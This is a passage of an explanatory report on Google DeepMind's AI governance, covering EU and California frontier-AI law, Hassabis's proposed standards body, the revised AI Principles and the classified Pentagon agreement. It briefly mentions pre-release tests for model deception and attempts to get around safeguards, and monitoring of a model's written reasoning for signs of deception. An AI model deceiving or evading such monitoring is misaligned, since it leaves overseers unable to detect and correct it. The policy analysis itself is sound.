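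By then Google also had legal duties. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google has signed the accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary but which developers that sign can use to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models agree to adopt a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. The code lists four risks (weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) that closely match Google's own list.

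California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A reporting delay like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably be illegal there. Google might reply that an experimental release doesn't count, since the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that would be hard to argue for a product open to the public.

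These laws illustrate Lue's call for harmonized standards. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt. Under the European code, the developer must report the theft within five days. Under California's law, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, and the developer then has 15 days to report it. Google needs lawyers to keep track of the difference, and California officials may never hear about a theft that was reported to Brussels. A common definition would help both the company and the regulators, provided it was the stricter one.

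Companies' practices are already fairly similar in outline. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds as a shared feature of twelve developers' policies, although each developer chooses its own thresholds.

Both laws also have the problem Lue raised with Semafor. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's threshold is 10^26. A model that gets its strength from computing longer when it answers could stay below either threshold. The EU's rule is more flexible because the European Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk anyway. Lue has no known public position on either law.

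### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis proposed instead to measure what models can do. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would define frontier models by their benchmark scores and revise its tests frequently, perhaps every quarter at first. This would directly address the problem Lue had described.

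He based the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees American brokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The requirement could also cover foreign and openly released models, but models below the frontier would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

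Hassabis had been briefing the Trump administration and other laboratory heads for months, and he told Axios that he hoped the proposed watchdog would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). One reason for the hurry was that an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight the previous month, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Developers therefore had a commercial interest in predictable rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a government agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

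The plan addresses the problem of careless competitors better than Google's framework does. Google DeepMind concedes in the framework that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and a compulsory test would at least hold everyone selling in the United States to the same minimum. But industry would pay for most of the body's work, and the leading laboratories would help write its first tests. Hassabis wanted the body to develop its own tests eventually, but until then it would depend on the companies it was judging. He was much less specific about the slowdown. He did not say what would trigger it or what penalty a laboratory would face for refusing, and a Chinese developer shut out of the American market could keep training models.

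Hassabis goes further than Lue's known statements on both compulsory approval and a slowdown. In 2024 Lue asked for common evaluations and shared ways of managing risk, and in 2026 CNBC reported that he wanted harmonized standards. A government could adopt all of these and still let developers decide whether to release each model. Under the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, an outside body could keep a model like Argon off the American market even after Google's own reviewers had approved it. Lue also looked to international summits to build agreement, while Hassabis wanted the United States to go first and other countries to join later. Axios described the plan as a personal manifesto, so it doesn't commit Lue, but there is no public sign that he disagrees with it.

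## National security work and the test of benefits against risks, 2026

In January 2026, Lue answered questions at a Google DeepMind staff meeting. Employees asked how the company's work with the Pentagon and the robot maker Boston Dynamics fit with the AI Principles, Google's public statement of how it will develop and use AI. His remarks became public on March 20, when Business Insider reported on a recording of the meeting.

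Lue said Google had a "robust process" for reviewing national security work. According to Telecomlive's *Google sent ‘clear message’ to employees worried about Pentagon deals*, he said the process covered safety, responsibility and privacy, and he reminded staff that Google had revised its principles the year before. Claw Times, a minor news site, quotes his test most fully: "The north star for the analysis is whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks."

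Accounts differ on who told staff that Google was "leaning more" into national security work. TechSpot and Telecomlive's *As Google strengthens partnership with Pentagon* attribute the phrase to Lue, while Claw Times attributes it to Hassabis. All three relied on the same Business Insider article, so the fact that more of them name Lue is only weak evidence that he said it. The two men don't seem to have disagreed about the policy. Hassabis told the meeting that he was "very comfortable" with Google's approach and that "it's incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments."

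### How the AI Principles changed

The 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to Hassabis, as quoted in the AI newsletter Transformer. Google set its own limits in 2018, after employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against Maven and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot, and Google chose not to renew the contract.

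Google's 2018 AI principles included a list headed "Applications we will not pursue." In it, Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, the company said it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess in each case "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks." It would also consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available. At the staff meeting, Lue repeated the published test of benefits against risks almost word for word.

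Under its 2018 list, Google already weighed benefits against risks for technologies with a material risk of harm, but weapons designed to injure people were off-limits however large their benefits. After the 2025 revision, Google could weigh the benefits of those weapons too. Hassabis defended the change that month in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying, "Our values and our intent has not changed." He said the difference was that large language models were now widely available.

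A fixed prohibition is easier to check, because a reviewer has to decide only whether a project is on the list, and employees or journalists can often check this themselves. It also binds the company before anyone offers it a large contract. But it can rule out good projects, such as a targeting aid that would reduce civilian deaths by making strikes more accurate. The old wording also fitted general-purpose models badly, because injuring people is not Gemini's main purpose even if an army uses it to choose targets.

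A case-by-case test can handle both problems, but it depends on estimates that reviewers make in private while working for a company that may want the contract. Google has never said how far the benefits must exceed the risks to outweigh them "substantially."

The two approaches also differ in how reviewers handle doubt. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Under a prohibition, not knowing how the customer would use the technology was a reason to stay out, whereas reviewers weighing benefits against risks can guess at what they don't know.

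### Big Sleep, a case where the test works

Big Sleep, which Lue praised in 2025, is an AI agent that searches software for security flaws. Google DeepMind built it with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers, and SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release. In July 2025 Google announced that the agent had found another SQLite flaw, one that attackers already knew about and were preparing to exploit.

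Everyone who installs such a fix benefits. The main risk, as with Gemini 4 Argon, is that attackers could use the same ability, but Google controls much of that risk because its own staff run the agent and report flaws privately to the people who can fix them. Users who are slow to update remain exposed once the details are public. Still, Google can count the flaws and the fixes, and it can stop if the results are bad. On these facts the benefits substantially exceed the risks. The 2018 principles would also have allowed the project.

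The balance of benefits and risks could change with a different user. If an intelligence agency ran the same agent and kept the flaws secret so that it could break into foreign networks, everyone else who used the software would stay exposed. Whether the spying justified that exposure would depend on the targets, how long the agency kept each flaw secret, and the chance that a criminal found it in the meantime, and Google would probably know none of these things.

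### A contract on classified networks

This problem arises generally on classified networks, where a supplier may never learn what its product is used for. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over its 2026 Pentagon agreement, raised it in an essay that July. Managers had reassured staff that the military would get only "API access," meaning that military software could send requests to the model. Turner guessed that the requests would go to servers inside secure government facilities, with no connection back to Google. If so, Google's staff could not see harmful requests and therefore could not refuse them.

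The result of Lue's test can depend on how likely reviewers think misuse is. Suppose, hypothetically, that they value a contract's benefits at 100 units and the worst likely misuse would do 2,000 units of harm. If the chance of that misuse is 1%, the expected harm is 20, a fifth of the benefits. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is 200, twice the benefits. With Big Sleep, Google can narrow such a range by watching what happens, but on a classified network it may never find out which figure was right, and so be unable to correct a bad decision.

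Google could still judge the contract as a whole, using the customer's record, the law and the terms of the deal. The terms would then matter more than in an ordinary sale. If someone could enforce a binding ban on certain uses, reviewers could leave those uses out of the estimate. An auditor with a security clearance could check the uses without revealing them to Google.

Military use also poses a technical risk. One safeguard in Google's Frontier Safety Framework is to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner argued that a military data center would by default have no staff trained to do this. The Pentagon could train its staff, but Google would have to trust the Pentagon's assurance that it had.

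### The April 2026 agreement

Google's work for the Pentagon expanded in stages. In March it began supplying Gemini agents to automate routine jobs across a workforce of three million, starting on unclassified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said "then we'll get to classified and top secret," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). HRKatha's *Google doubles down on defence deals; reassures staff on AI ethics* (2026) described administrative tasks such as summarizing documents and analyzing contracts. Google could weigh the benefits and risks of these tasks about as easily as those of any office software.

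The classified talks took place under pressure. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Turner wrote that a January 9 Pentagon memo gave all AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Lue's staff meeting took place before the dispute with Anthropic became public, so his remarks were not a response to it.

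On April 27, Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work with the Pentagon. Within hours The Information reported that Google had already signed, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The public knows the terms mainly from press reports:

- The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose," including on classified networks.
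- The agreement contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight.
- Google may not "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," in the wording that IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quoted.
- Google must adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

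Accounts differ on how strong the second term is. IBTimes UK described it as a bar on those uses. Turner said the agreement's "should not" wording was not binding, which made Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's. Even if the limits are binding, Google has no obvious way to detect a breach on a network it can't see.

The word "lawful" also rules out less than it seems to. US law does not ban autonomous weapons, and Turner argued that Congress wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind. For instance, an agency could lawfully collect scattered records about millions of people and then use a model to infer which of them disliked the government.

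The duty to adjust filters makes it harder to apply Google's other criterion, its 2025 distinction between custom work and widely available technology. A version of Gemini with its safeguards changed for one customer falls somewhere between the two. Google told Business Insider that the agreement was an amendment to an existing contract. That is a fair description of the contract, but it doesn't show that the risks were unchanged.

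### Google's defense

More than 600 employees eventually signed the letter, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026). Many worked at DeepMind or in Google's cloud business. The signers warned of "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation and business, and argued that the company would no longer be able to track how the military used Gemini once it ran on secret systems. In Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, a DeepMind researcher said the agreement surprised staff partly because senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands.

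Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the letter in a message to staff the next day, according to Miller (2026) in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. Walker said Google would keep supporting defense agencies responsibly, and that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, as summarized in Particle.news' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Work as 600+ Employees Urge Ban*. He thus stated Google's opposition to the two uses that worried staff most, but did not answer their point about tracking.

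Hassabis's appeal to democratically elected governments gives Google a better argument, because voters can remove a government but not Google's board. There is also a case for denying Google a veto over military operations, since few people would want a software supplier to be able to halt one halfway through. But a company can refuse certain uses before it signs a contract, as Anthropic had done, without running operations. Secrecy also weakens the appeal to voters, who can't punish a government for uses of AI they never hear about.

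Lue's earlier argument about wide availability also has some force. OpenAI and xAI had signed agreements with similar language in March, and Turner conceded that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon whatever Google did. Refusing would therefore have prevented little harm, but signing also brought little benefit, because the Pentagon could get a comparable model elsewhere. Availability from rivals reduces both the benefits and the risks that Lue's test compares.

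DeepMind staff also sought some formal power over such decisions. In May, Fortune (2026) reported on their bid to unionize, which the Communication Workers Union supported. They asked for an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. The wider campaign included plans for "research strikes," in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

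### Turner's proposal and the resignations

Turner had tried to change the agreement before leaving. He drafted a 25-page framework that ruled out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defense. A seven-member body, including two members from Google's cloud business, would review contracts, and any delay would be limited to ten days. Company leaders could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose that they had done so.

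The framework combined a few fixed prohibitions with case-by-case review of everything else. It would have let employees check whether the process was as robust as Lue said. The Pentagon would probably have rejected the terms, as Turner admitted, and Google would then have had to choose between walking away and giving in.

Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, who asked for two senior policy employees to evaluate it. One referred Turner to some of their staff, who seemed to like the framework but said he would not hear back for months. Turner never received an assessment from either employee. His essay does not name the two, and Lue's name does not appear in it.

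Turner also reported the best evidence for Lue's "robust process." Google had stopped bidding for a drone contract, which he took to mean that the company's ethics review had "teeth that bite, at least sometimes." The purpose of a drone contract is fairly clear from the start, so reviewers can judge it much as they would have under the old prohibition. The classified agreement gave them far less to judge. Both outcomes are consistent with reviewers taking seriously the uses they can identify.

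More people left in the following months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August. He had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but no public information ties his departure to the Pentagon agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the departures of two DeepMind researchers drew attention in October, and the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

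Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electrical grids, was one of those who resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she objected to Google's contracts with both the American and Israeli militaries. She had stopped working the day after news of the April agreement, using sick leave and vacation. "I no longer believe that our technology will have a net positive impact," she wrote to colleagues. Liguori weighed benefits against risks, as Lue had told staff to do, and reached the opposite conclusion about the whole technology.
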